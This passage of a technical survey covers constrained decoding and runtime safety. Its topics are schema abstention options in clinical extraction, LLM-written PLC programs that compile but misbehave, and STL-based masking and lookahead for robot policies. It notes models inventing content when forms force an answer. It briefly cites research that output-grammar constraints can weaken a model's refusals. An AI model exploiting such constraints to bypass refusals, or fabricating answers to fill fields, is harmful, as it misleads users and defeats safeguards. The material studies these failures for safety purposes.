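The option solved the problem completely for GPT-5.5 but made little or no difference for most open-weight models. Haiku did worse with it. Without the option, Haiku produced a prose explanation of why it could not answer, instead of filling in the form, in all 40 trials. With it, Haiku filled in the form with made-up content in more than half the trials.

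These forms were part of the prompt, so a model could still refuse by breaking the format. Usman then enforced the form with a grammar for five open-weight models. The models invented content in 98 to 100% of trials without an option to abstain, and in 100% of trials with one. In 200 trials with the option, they never used it for the mood, the themes or the typical reaction. They used it 12 times for the level of controversy, a less important field, so the mask was not blocking the option.

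Telling the model not to guess was also unreliable. In a smaller test with six models, an instruction not to infer the mood made no difference to four of them when the field was required. With the instruction, Phi-4 invented nothing, but only because it left every field empty, which a mask enforcing the required fields would have prevented.

The type of field also affects whether a model invents an answer. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in a form about 20 untranscribed support calls. It invented the customer's mood every time, because the form required a choice from a list, but never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text and the model could write that none was available. When the form included an option to abstain, the model didn't invent anything.

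An option to abstain could also lead a model to withhold answers that are in the text. When Usman supplied the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in all the required fields correctly. But the form didn't let them abstain, and Usman gives no figure for how often they would have done so unnecessarily.

Usman's posts and support calls are synthetic, and the results may not carry over to medicine. Behaviour differed greatly even between the two tests, with Sonnet usually inventing the reaction to a post but never a customer's mood or words. A hospital should therefore test its own form with its own model. It could remove the unit from some dictations to count how often the model invents one, and leave it in others to count how often the model abstains unnecessarily.

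Some clinical schemas already allow for missing information. In the prescription format from *Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025), the total and daily quantities are optional, and the model is instructed to enter "NA" if the text gives no duration. The unit field in the hospital order could allow "mg", "mcg", "not_stated" or "unclear", and the software could send orders with either of the last two values to a pharmacist. In the support-call test, Opus 4.8 refused to fill in the form and returned its own JSON object with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. A mask would allow such an answer only if the schema included one, like the "cannot_process" object suggested earlier.

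A model also needs to refuse requests it should not fulfil. Security research such as *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) has found that output constraints can weaken a model's refusals.

### Control programs that compile but fail

Factories use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that operate motors, valves and grippers. A PLC runs in short cycles called scans, each time reading the sensors, running its program and updating its outputs. A wrong program can damage equipment or injure someone, even if it has no syntax errors.

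Glick, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025) used a mask in *LLM4SFC* to generate sequential function charts, a flowchart-like notation for industrial control programs. They had 2,390 charts from industrial projects and held out a tenth for testing. The mask raised the rate of valid charts from about 15% to about 70% for open-weight models. With up to ten attempts per chart, GPT-4.1 reached 96.7% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 95.0%. These rates fell to 94.8% and 85.6% when the charts also had to pass a safety check, such as whether the program can reach all its final steps.

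This safety check covers only the order of the steps. A chart that opens a gripper instead of closing it could still pass. Glick and colleagues measured agreement with the user's description only through a similarity score, which they also calculated for invalid charts. The study therefore reports no rate of correct programs.

Three studies tested how the generated programs behave. They checked the programs after generation instead of using a mask, but their results are still relevant because a mask for grammar and types can at best ensure that a program compiles. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. *SemaPLC* (2026) describes a system that checks and revises programs in several stages. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected the programs to a simulated plant and ran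 each one under several conditions.

| Study | Tasks | Model | Valid | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 301 | Eight models | 84.0% compiled | 72.1% gave the right outputs |
| *SemaPLC* | 65 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.6% for compilation | 54.1% for behaviour during operation |
| Kim and colleagues | 100 | GPT-5.5 | 98.2% passed a check of code format and connections | 61.5% completed the task without a safety violation |

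One of Chen's examples is a four-bit shift register. At each signal, a new bit should enter the first position and every old bit should move along by one. GPT-4o's program put the new bit in the first position, then copied that position into the second, and so on, so all four positions received the new bit. When a 0 entered a register containing 1111, the result was 0000 instead of 0111. A reset two scans later hid the error, so a test that checked only the final output would have passed the program. Checking only the final scan missed 98 of 157 faulty programs, and checking every fifth scan missed 34.

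A higher compilation rate is also weak evidence that behaviour has improved. When SemaPLC added tests that run the program, its behaviour score rose from 43.7% to 54.1%, while its compilation rate rose only from 83.1% to 84.6%.

Kim's team shows how timing can make a valid program unsafe. A program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes more slowly than expected, the lift rises without the workpiece. In one task, closing takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds, so a fixed wait of 0.15 seconds would be long enough in some runs and too short in others. A correct program waits until a sensor confirms that the gripper is holding the workpiece.

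The failures were most common when several jobs shared equipment. GPT-5.5 completed about 84% of the easy and medium tasks but only 25% of these hard ones. In the hard tasks that involved moving machinery, 65% of the runs violated a safety rule. Compiler checks did not prevent such failures. When programs from two other systems had passed a compiler, 44% and 40% of their runs still failed the task, violated a safety rule or both.

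A model can also repeat its own mistake when it writes the checks. The Agents4PLC system generated both a program for handing over a workpiece and the properties that the program had to satisfy. The program waited for confirmation that the receiver had the workpiece before releasing it. In the plant, the receiver could confirm this only after the release, so the machine waited forever. The program passed the checks because the properties contained the same mistake, even though the system had written them without reference to the code.

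The simulated plant, which models how long devices take to respond, exposed this error. But it does not model contact forces or bending parts, and Kim and colleagues have not compared it with measurements from real equipment. A program that passes every simulated run could therefore still drop a workpiece in the factory.

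## Constraining robot actions by predicting the next state

A robot policy is a model that takes in camera images, and often an instruction in words, and returns the next action. It chooses actions while the robot moves, whereas the control programs in the last section were complete before a machine ran them. Some policies generate actions as tokens, as language models generate text. *ShieldVLA* (2026) lists 20 actions for one household robot, including moving forward, rotating left, closing the gripper and declaring the task done.

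A mask can enforce the format of robot commands as it does for JSON. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), a general vision-language model writes movements as signed decimal numbers, and a grammar blocks missing signs and stray words. A well-formed command can still drive an arm into a table, because the safety rule applies to the robot's position and speed after the action, and the command contains neither. The text that results from adding a token is known exactly, but a robot's next state also depends on the world it acts in, as Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues point out in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026). The mask therefore needs a dynamics model to predict which actions would break the rule.

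Many newer policies produce continuous movements and have no tokens to mask. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) adds a safeguard to one such policy, π<sub>0.5</sub>, and tests it in simulation on moving a bottle past an obstacle. The share of safe steps rose from 78% to 100%, but the number of completed attempts fell from 13 to 11 out of 30. The time needed to compute each group of actions rose from 0.07 to 1.35 seconds.

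### Plans written in words

Prediction is easiest when a plan consists of named steps, such as "walk to bathroom", and the software assumes that each step has the effect given in its name. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption for household robots. A person states rules in English, such as that the robot must turn on the coffee machine before picking up a book. A language model translates the rules into linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for the order of events, which the earlier drone test also used. An expert checks the formulas, and the software combines them into an automaton.

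The automaton then tracks the plan as GPT-4 writes it. If a step leads to a dead end, the software removes the step, adds an explanation to the prompt and has GPT-4 write another step. Yang and colleagues included the explanation because GPT-4 tends to replace a blocked step with a similar one.

They tested this in a simulated home, first with rules about the order of rooms and then with rules about objects. The table gives percentages of runs:

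| Method | Rooms, goal reached | Rooms, no rule broken | Objects, goal reached | Objects, no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 90 | 38 | 94 | 30 |
| Rules in the prompt | 100 | 56 | 100 | 56 |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 76 | 84 | 88 | 94 |
| Safety chip, expert-checked formulas | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the expert's check. Without it, the software sometimes enforced a mistranslated rule, which let real violations through and blocked harmless steps.

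On a Spot robot with up to ten rules, the safety chip again prevented every violation, while putting the rules in the prompt prevented them in 34% of runs. With more than five rules, that share fell to zero. In three further tests where the rules made the task impossible, the safety chip stopped the robot, but under the other methods the robot tried to finish and broke the rules. All these results depend on the software having the true state of every object. In the simulated home it read this from the simulator, and for the Spot tests Yang's team assumed that no mechanical failures would occur.

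Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *SELP*, replaced the expert with a vote and the new prompt with a mask:

1. A language model explains and paraphrases the user's command 20 times, and a model trained for translation turns each paraphrase into ten LTL formulas.
2. The software groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence and picks one from the largest group.
3. It converts this formula into an automaton.
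4. A version of Llama 2 trained on efficient plans proposes the next step. If that step leads to a dead end, the software masks it and draws again.

In one example, the user forbids visiting landmark A before landmark B. The model's first choice is A, with a probability of 0.75, but the mask blocks it, so B becomes the most probable next stop.

Wu's team tested SELP on 500 tasks for a drone in a twelve-room building and 500 for an arm that sorts blocks. A plan counted as safe if it met the whole specification, and as complete if it finished the task regardless of the rules:

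| Method | Drone, safe | Drone, complete | Drone, planning time | Blocks, safe | Blocks, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, rules in the prompt | 37.6% | 78.2% | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 66.0% |
| Safety chip | 84.4% | 91.8% | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 86.2% |
| SELP without the mask | 80.8% | 95.4% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 88.4% |
| SELP | 95.2% | 100% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 99.4% |

The mask raised safety by 14 points for the drone and 24 for the arm. It also made safe drone flights about 8% longer. Every drone plan was complete, but 4.8% broke a rule. A working mask allows only plans that fit the formula, so the most likely cause is a wrong formula. Voting had raised translation accuracy from 88% to 98% for the drone and from 87% to 95% for the arm.

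Voting corrects errors that differ from one paraphrase to the next. In one of Wu's examples, a command requires a visit to B immediately after any visit to A. One paraphrase turned it into an order to visit A and then B, and the others outvoted it. If a command's wording leads to the same error in most paraphrases, the vote selects the wrong formula, and the mask then enforces that formula on every plan.

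SELP's automaton advances once per step and treats "Goto B_landmark" as arrival at B. It does not check which rooms the drone crosses on the way or how close the drone comes to a wall.

### Rules about measured positions

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends temporal logic to measured quantities. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the distance to the wall is more than 0.5 metres". STL combines them using "and", "or", "not" and three time operators. **G** means "at every moment", **F** means "at some moment", and *p* **U** *q* means that *p* must hold until *q* becomes true. Each time operator can have a time limit, such as "within ten seconds".

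Four common rules for a mobile robot look like this, where R, A and B are areas of the floor and each letter stands for "the robot is in this area":

| Rule | Formula | What the software must know |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid R | **G** ¬R | The position |
| Stay inside A or B | **G** (A ∨ B) | The position |
| Visit A before B | ¬B **U** A | The position, and whether the robot has already been in A |
| Never return to A after reaching B | **G** (B → **G** ¬A) | The position, and whether the robot has already been in B |

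A mask can enforce the first two by checking each new position. The other two also need a record of the past. For the ordered visit, a mask can keep the robot out of B, but it cannot make the robot go to A.

STL also measures how much a path satisfies or violates a rule. This number, called the STL robustness, is computed from the rule's formula. An inequality gives the signed distance to its limit, "not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. **G** takes the smallest value over time, and **F** takes the largest.

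Suppose a hospital's delivery robot must stay out of a square metre of floor, from *x* = 2 to *x* = 3 and from *z* = 0 to *z* = 1. Its robustness at one position is then:

$$\rho(x, z) = \max(2 - x,\ x - 3,\ -z,\ z - 1)$$

The robot drives straight towards the square in steps of 0.2 metres:

| Step | Position (*x*, *z*) | Robustness at this position | Robustness of the path so far |
|---|---|---|---|
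| 0 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (1.7, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | (1.9, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | (2.1, 0.5) | –0.1 | –0.1 |

The path breaks the rule by ten centimetres at its worst point, and nothing the robot does later can raise the path's robustness. If the robot turns away after step 2 and keeps its distance, the robustness stays at 0.1.

The number is easy to interpret here because every term is in metres. If a rule also limits speed, the software compares metres with metres per second, and the result depends on how the developer scales them.

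### Two ways to use the prediction

*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2026) brought signal temporal logic (STL) into constrained decoding for robot policies. The method, also described in *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025), uses a dynamics model *f* to predict the next state for each candidate action, then checks that state against the STL rule. It also needs access to the policy's logits.

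The dynamics model is a unicycle, which describes the robot as a point with a position and a heading θ. In its simplest form, an action moves the point forward by a distance *d* or turns it by an angle ω:

$$x' = x + d\cos\theta, \qquad z' = z + d\sin\theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \omega$$

The hard version masks every action whose predicted state violates the rule φ. With *s* for the present state and *z<sub>i</sub>* for the logit of action *a<sub>i</sub>*:

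$$\tilde{z}_i = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } f(s, a_i) \text{ violates } \varphi \\ z_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The soft version forbids nothing. It computes the robustness *r<sub>i</sub>* of each predicted state and raises the logits of safer actions more:

$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i + \beta\, e^{\alpha r_i}$$

The developer chooses α and β. The table applies both versions to the delivery robot at step 2, with α = 1, β = 5 and invented probabilities for the policy:

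| Action | Predicted robustness | Policy | Hard masking | Soft reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | –0.1 | 70% | 0% | 38% |
| Turn left | 0.1 | 15% | 50% | 22% |
| Turn right | 0.1 | 10% | 33% | 15% |
| Move back | 0.3 | 5% | 17% | 25% |

The soft version still drives the robot into the square more than a third of the time. Doubling β to 10 lowers this to 10%, but the robot then moves back 63% of the time, although the policy gave that action a probability of only 5%. The exponential in the formula also grows faster and faster, so a step away from the square changes the logits more when the robot is already far from it than when it is close. A developer could prevent this by capping the robustness at a distance that is safe enough.

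Kapoor's team defends the soft version, reweighting, partly because the dynamics model can make errors. If the model wrongly predicts a violation, hard masking rules out an action that may be safe. Reweighting keeps that action available, but it also keeps unsafe actions available.

The paper's goal is exact conditioning, but hard masking is a form of local masking. It doesn't reduce the probability that the policy heads for the forbidden square, and it blocks actions only at the edge. Exact conditioning would make an early detour more likely if the policy usually goes on to cross the square.

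### Results in simulated homes

Kapoor's team tested three navigation policies in computer-generated homes. SPOC learned by imitating shortest paths, while FLaRe and PoliFormer also used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The robot had to find objects while either avoiding randomly placed one-metre squares or staying inside randomly chosen rooms.

A fourth method, filtering, lets the policy choose an action and replaces it with a turn on the spot if the prediction shows a violation. (A later section covers such backup controllers.) Each cell gives the percentage of runs that kept the rule, then the percentage that completed the task, over 200 runs:

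| Method | Avoid, SPOC | Avoid, FLaRe | Avoid, PoliFormer | Stay inside, SPOC | Stay inside, FLaRe | Stay inside, PoliFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 72 / 82.5 | 75.5 / 82 | 77 / 82.5 | 78 / 81.5 | 68 / 81 | 73 / 81.5 |
| Filtering | 100 / 72 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 75.5 | 100 / 72 | 100 / 66.5 | 100 / 67.5 |
| Hard masking | 100 / 72.5 | 100 / 81 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 76.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 100 / 72.5 |
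| Soft reweighting | 93 / 76 | 83 / 82.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 | 95.5 / 80 | 80 / 71.5 | 85.5 / 77.5 |

Hard masking prevented every violation and reduced task success by 1 to 13.5 points. The paper describes the loss as 5 to 10 points, but its table shows this wider range. Hard masking completed more tasks than filtering in all six columns of the table, by 0.5 to 5 points. With 200 runs per cell, a gap of that size in a single column could be chance, but because hard masking did better in all six, it likely has a small real advantage.

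The lower success rate makes hard masking look worse than it is, because an unconstrained robot can complete a task after driving through a forbidden area. With SPOC and the avoidance rule, only 72% of unconstrained runs obeyed the rule, so at most 72% were both safe and successful. If safety and success were unrelated, that share would be about 59%. Under hard masking every run was safe, and 72.5% were also successful. For all three policies, the share of safe and successful runs under hard masking exceeded the unconstrained policy's upper limit on the avoidance rule. On the rule to stay inside, it came within 1.5 points of that limit.

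The soft version helps some policies more than others. It eliminated 75% of SPOC's violations of the avoidance rule but only 31% of FLaRe's. The best value of β also varied. For PoliFormer, raising β to 10 improved both safety and task success, but raising it further reduced success. For FLaRe, every increase in safety came with a drop in task success. A hospital that wants to keep a robot out of an operating theatre would need the hard version, since even SPOC under the soft version entered a forbidden area in 7% of runs.

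Failures under hard masking are also easier to notice here than in the pharmacy order. A robot that cannot enter an area may turn in circles or give up, and staff will see that the delivery hasn't arrived.

### Safety learned in training

A developer can also train a policy to avoid harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, built a set of simulated household tasks with typical hazards, such as narrow corners, fragile objects standing close together and a knife on the edge of a table. Each violation has a cost of 1. Training maximises task reward while keeping the expected cost *c<sub>i</sub>* of each kind of violation below a limit *b<sub>i</sub>*:

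$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le b_i$$

The factor γ gives later violations slightly less weight. Zhang's team set the limit at 20% of the cost that FLaRe reached after training, so the method accepts some violations by design. The table compares the two policies:

| Task | FLaRe, success | FLaRe, mean cost | SafeVLA, success | SafeVLA, mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 12.4 | 86.5% | 1.9 |
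| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 7.1 | 92.8% | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 43.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

SafeVLA reduced the total safety cost by about 84% without lowering task success, whereas hard masking usually lowers it. It was also safer than FLaRe on tasks it could not complete, with a mean cost of 2.2 compared with 71.7.

However, SafeVLA's robot still caused about eight violations per task when fetching objects. Its learned safe behaviour also depends on what the camera sees. When the researchers changed the colours in the scene, violations per task rose from 1.9 to 3.1 for finding an object and from about eight to 15.3 for fetching one. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective and has no mechanism to enforce a limit while the robot runs.

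Kapoor and colleagues object mainly that SafeVLA cannot take on a new rule without further training. If a hospital closes a corridor because of a spill, staff can add the area to SafeDec's rule within minutes. But SafeDec can enforce only rules about what its dynamics model predicts. A unicycle model tracks only position and heading, so it cannot predict that an arm movement will knock a knife off a table. *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models*, the project's explanatory article, gives the example of a rule against entering the bedroom while carrying food. SafeDec could not enforce that rule with a unicycle model unless the software also tracked what the robot was carrying.

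The published figures for the two methods aren't directly comparable, because SafeVLA's cost counts collisions and damage while SafeDec's rate concerns areas of the floor. The methods can also be combined. Kapoor's team applied SafeDec to two policies already trained for safety and reported that it substantially reduced their remaining safety cost.

### What "provably" assumes

The abstract of *SafeDec* states that the generated actions "provably satisfy STL specifications under assumed dynamics". The proof is short for the hard version and a rule such as "avoid R". The robot starts outside R, and the mask allows only actions whose predicted next position is also outside R, so if every prediction is right, the robot is outside R after every step.

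The proof also needs at least one allowed action at every step. A unicycle robot always has one, because turning on the spot doesn't change its position. A vehicle that needs several metres to stop may have no allowed action left by the time the mask first blocks an action, so its mask has to predict further ahead, as the next section explains.

Even with perfect predictions, the rule can let the robot enter a forbidden square, because it checks only the position after each step and not the path between steps. With steps of 20 centimetres, the robot can cut up to 10 centimetres into the corner of the square without any checked position being inside. The formula also treats the robot as a point, so half of the robot's body may be inside the square when the point is just outside. A developer can correct both problems by enlarging the forbidden area.

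Wrong predictions are harder to deal with. Kapoor's team simulated these by adding random errors of 0.01 metres to each movement and 1 degree to each turn, or about 5% and 3% of a normal step. The share of runs that followed the rule fell only slightly for all three policies. The team calls this graceful degradation, which fairly describes the average, but the hard version is meant to prevent every violation, so even one breaks its guarantee.

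The test also covers only small, random errors, which partly cancel out. A worn wheel that always pulls left produces errors that add up, and a wet floor can make a robot slide much further than a centimetre. People and trolleys move, so a fixed map of forbidden areas may be out of date by the time the robot arrives.

The mask can use STL robustness to allow for known errors. If the predicted position is never wrong by more than 5 centimetres, the mask can require a robustness of at least 0.05 instead of 0, and the proof holds again, because moving a point by 5 centimetres changes its distance to an edge by at most 5 centimetres. If the errors are random and have no upper limit, no margin gives certainty. With a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and a margin of 3 centimetres, the chance of crossing a straight edge is at most about 0.13% per step. Over a hundred steps along that edge, each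 ending exactly at the margin, the chance would rise to about 13%.

The mask also depends on an accurate estimate of the robot's current position. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* lists this among its assumptions, along with rules that specialists have written in terms of positions. If the estimate is off by half a metre, the mask can keep the estimated position outside the forbidden area while the real robot drives through it. A log based on the same estimate would record no violations, so the error could go unnoticed. To detect it, the hospital needs a separate measurement, such as one from a sensor at the edge of the area.

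The paper suggests replacing the unicycle model with a learned dynamics model. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) already uses one to adjust a robot's planned movements to increase their predicted robustness. A learned model can describe slipping or a heavy load if its training data include them, but it may be badly wrong in situations the data do not cover.

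*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) addresses uncertainty about the present state. Its monitor estimates STL robustness from camera images, for rules about what has happened so far, then lowers the estimate by a margin derived from its errors on separate test recordings. If the margin covers 95% of those errors, the true robustness should be at least as high as the lowered estimate about 95% of the time. The developer can change the rule within a fixed family without retraining the monitor. The percentage applies only while new scenes resemble the recordings, so a monitor calibrated in daylight gives no such assurance for the same corridor at night.

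## Constraining robot actions by looking several steps ahead

Suppose the hospital's delivery robot must reach its charger within 60 steps, or its battery runs out in a corridor. The charger is 20 steps away. At each step, the robot can drive one step towards the charger, drive one step away or wait. Its policy is searching for a missing trolley and keeps driving away. The robot's spare steps are the steps left before the deadline minus the steps it needs to get to the charger:

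| Steps taken | Distance to charger | Steps left | Spare steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 19 | 39 | 41 | 2 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 21 | 41 | 39 | –2 |

Every move away from the charger uses up two spare steps, one for the move and one for the way back. None of these 21 moves breaks the rule, because the robot may be anywhere before the deadline. After the 21st, the robot has hit nothing and entered no forbidden area, but it is in a dead end because no sequence of actions can get it to the charger in time.

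A check that predicts only the next state, like the one in *SafeDec*, would allow all 21 moves and find the problem at step 60, when it is too late to fix. Waiting isn't a safe default here either. It never takes a robot into a forbidden area, but it uses up a spare step, and waiting when none are left guarantees failure.

### Viable prefixes in the physical world

The robot's path so far is a viable prefix as long as the number of spare steps isn't negative. Distance-guided decoding uses the same subtraction to finish a text within its token limit.

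For text, an engine can determine exactly whether a valid completion exists. The automata in the proof by Bhat and colleagues are pruned to remove dead ends, so checking one token ahead is enough. A one-step check on a robot applies the same test without the pruning, so it can allow an action that leads to a dead end.

To exclude every action that would make breaking the rule unavoidable, a robot's controller would need to know all the states from which it can still follow the rule. Control engineers call this set of states the viability kernel. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) computed it in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* for a simulated robot with two position and two velocity coordinates, but they consider it too slow to compute in real time for systems with many dimensions.

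Looking for a single course of action that works takes much less computation. If a simulated route gets the robot to the charger in time, a completion exists, provided the simulation is right. If that route fails, another might still succeed. A mask built this way is therefore sound but not complete, meaning that it allows no dead ends but may forbid harmless actions.

### A second policy that only follows the rule

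Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, apply this idea to policies that choose from a fixed list of actions. Their robot has an instruction in words, such as finding a TV remote, and a separate rule in signal temporal logic (STL), such as reaching a charger within 60 steps. The method works as follows:

1. Before the run, the developer builds a secondary policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the rule. It uses the robot's position and a record of which parts of the rule the robot has already fulfilled.
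2. At each step, the main policy assigns a probability *p(a)* to every action *a*.
3. For each action, the software simulates that action and then lets the secondary policy drive the simulated robot until the deadline.
4. The software joins the simulated path to the path already travelled and computes the STL robustness. It sets *J(a)* to 1 if the result is positive and to 0 otherwise.
5. It replaces *p* with the closest distribution π that meets a threshold δ, and draws the action from π.

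"Closest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the last step solves this problem:

$$\min_\pi \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi(a) J(a) \ge \delta$$

With a threshold of 1, the solution is ordinary masking and rescaling. Because *J* is either 0 or 1, the condition holds only if π gives no probability to any action with *J* = 0. Let *S* be the set of remaining actions, *p(S)* their total probability and *p<sub>S</sub>(a)* = *p(a)*/*p(S)* the rescaled distribution. For any π restricted to *S*, the divergence splits into two parts:

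$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_S) - \log p(S)$$

The second part doesn't depend on π, and the first is zero only if π equals *p<sub>S</sub>*. Yüksel and Aksaray get the same result with Lagrange multipliers.

A lower threshold would leave some probability on dead ends. The table shows both cases for the delivery robot with one spare step left, using invented probabilities for the policy:

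| Action | Spare steps afterwards | Policy | Threshold 1 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive away | –1 | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Wait | 0 | 30% | 75% | 67.5% |
| Drive towards the charger | 1 | 10% | 25% | 22.5% |

The method makes the smallest change at each step, but not over the whole run. At the start, all three actions have *J* = 1, so the probabilities stay at 60, 30 and 10%. The robot drifts away from the charger until it has no spare steps, and then the mask forces it to drive straight there. If it drove away for the first 20 steps, the main policy has no influence on the remaining 40. Local masking has the same bias in text.

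### The guarantee and its conditions

Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the robot always satisfies the rule if the secondary policy can satisfy it from the starting position and the simulation matches the real robot exactly. Under these conditions, the secondary policy's first action has *J* = 1, so the mask allows at least one action at the start. After any allowed action, the secondary policy can still satisfy the rule from the new position, so the mask allows that policy's next action too. If the robot finishes its main task early, the secondary policy takes over until the rule is satisfied.

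The setting must also be static, and the software needs the floor plan and the location of every area named in the rule. Only small objects, such as the remote, may be in unknown places. If staff lock a door that is open on the floor plan, the simulation still routes the robot through it. Every action then seems safe until the robot reaches the door, when it may be too late for a detour.

A margin in the STL robustness can allow for position errors near a forbidden area, but not for delays that make the robot miss a deadline. For the charger rule, the robustness measures how far inside the charging area the robot gets, not how many steps it has to spare. The developer has to shorten the deadline instead. If worn wheels make each step up to 5% too short, a route planned for 57 steps takes at most 60, so the software should require arrival within 57 steps to meet a 60-step deadline.

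Yüksel and Aksaray first tested the method with the policy FLaRe in a simulated home with one alarm clock in the bedroom and another in the bathroom. Without a rule, the robot went straight to the bedroom clock. Under one rule, it had to stay out of the bedroom and stop at the charger within 150 steps, so it charged first and then found the clock in the bathroom. Under a second rule, it had to stay out of the bathroom and check the stove before charging, and it went to the stove, the charger and finally the bedroom.

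The main test used three policies and a harder rule, under which the robot had to visit three areas within 180 steps, in any order, and avoid two others. Its instruction was to find a laptop. Yüksel and Aksaray trained the secondary policy with two different methods, called Funnel and TGPO. Each cell gives the percentage of 200 runs that satisfied the rule, then the percentage that found the laptop:

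| Method | SPOC | PoliFormer | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 / 81.5 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Secondary policy trained with Funnel | 100 / 71.5 | 100 / 97.5 | 100 / 99 |
| Secondary policy trained with TGPO | 100 / 59 | 100 / 85 | 100 / 95.5 |

The zeros in the first row are expected, since those policies had no information about the rule. The perfect scores agree with the proof, but they come from one house and a simulation that met the proof's conditions. The table also omits the simplest alternative, in which the robot visits the three areas first and then looks for the laptop. A run could last 500 steps, so the robot would have had time to do both.

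The two secondary policies gave the same guarantee but affected the main task differently. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that the TGPO version can rescue the robot from fewer positions, so the mask forbids more actions. A developer who sees poor task performance may therefore need a better secondary policy rather than a different rule.

### How a backup route can forbid too much

Control engineers used similar checks before robots had language-model-style policies. Kim, Menon and colleagues compare three such checks in a simulated corridor. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. The only shelter on the way to the goal is a pocket in the side wall, and the backup policy drives the robot there.

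Two of the methods evaluate only an immediate or almost immediate switch to the backup policy. They kept sending the robot back to the pocket, and it never reached the goal. The third, gatekeeper, also evaluates switching later, after up to ten seconds under the main controller. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once, then drove on to the goal. Over five trials, gatekeeper used the main controller for 87.5% of the steps, compared with 55.3% and 28.8% for the other two.

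Predicting more of the main controller's route is easy in this test because the controller simply steers towards the goal. A policy that reacts to camera images is much harder to simulate, since the software would also have to predict the images. Yüksel and Aksaray avoid this problem by simulating only one action of the main policy, then simulating the remaining steps with a secondary policy that needs no camera.

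### The probability of finishing safely

In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen and colleagues ask how likely the main policy itself is to finish its task safely after each action. Let *h* be everything the robot has observed and done so far, and *Z(h, a)* the probability of safe completion if the robot takes action *a* and the same policy then continues. In its simplest form, their ideal rule is:

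$$q(a \mid h) \propto p(a \mid h)\, Z(h, a)$$

The full version also weights each possible future by its rewards and safety costs, and the result is called feasible-future mass. The formula has the same form as exact conditioning for text, where the extra factor is the probability of an acceptable ending. For a robot, the factor must also average over things the robot cannot sense and movements that don't go as planned.

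An example from the paper has four actions. The third and fourth columns show how a local safety check differs from the ideal rule:

| Action | Policy | Local check only | Ideal rule | Chance of safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | 59% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Safe dead end | 30% | 73% | 0% | 0 |
| Uncertain route | 7% | 18% | 33% | 1/4 |
| Reliable route | 4% | 9% | 67% | 1 |

The local check removes the shortcut, which makes the dead end by far the most likely choice. A mask that also removed dead ends would still leave the uncertain route twice as likely as the reliable one. The reliable route becomes the more likely choice only if the decoder weights each route by its probability of success.

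*Z* depends on which policy chooses the later actions. Suppose that at each step the delivery robot's policy drives away from the charger with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.3 and approaches it with probability 0.1. Without a constraint, the robot has about a 3 in 10<sup>16</sup> chance of reaching the charger in time. Each step toward the charger multiplies this chance by about six, and each step away divides it by about six. The ideal rule therefore changes the first action's probabilities to about 10% for driving away, 30% for waiting and 60% for approaching. The robot heads for the charger from the start, whereas the mask with a secondary policy leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged until the robot has no spare steps left.

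If *Z* is zero, the main policy never finishes safely from that point, but another controller might. A developer with a reliable secondary policy would forbid too many actions by relying on *Z* alone.

### What VICS-G computes instead

Calculating *Z* exactly would take far too long while a robot is moving, so Nguyen's team built an approximation called VICS-G. It proceeds in four steps:

1. The policy draws an action. A gate accepts it unless it repeats an action that has just failed or caused a collision, would end the task too early, or breaks an explicit ban.
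2. If the gate objects, the software collects the 12 most probable actions and the one already drawn. It discards those that fail its safety and task checks, and usually also those less than about 1/400 as probable as the top choice.
3. It scores the rest by adding the logarithm of the policy's probability, a local safety score and a small correction for the future.
4. It carries out the action with the best score if that action passes a final check, and otherwise keeps the original one.

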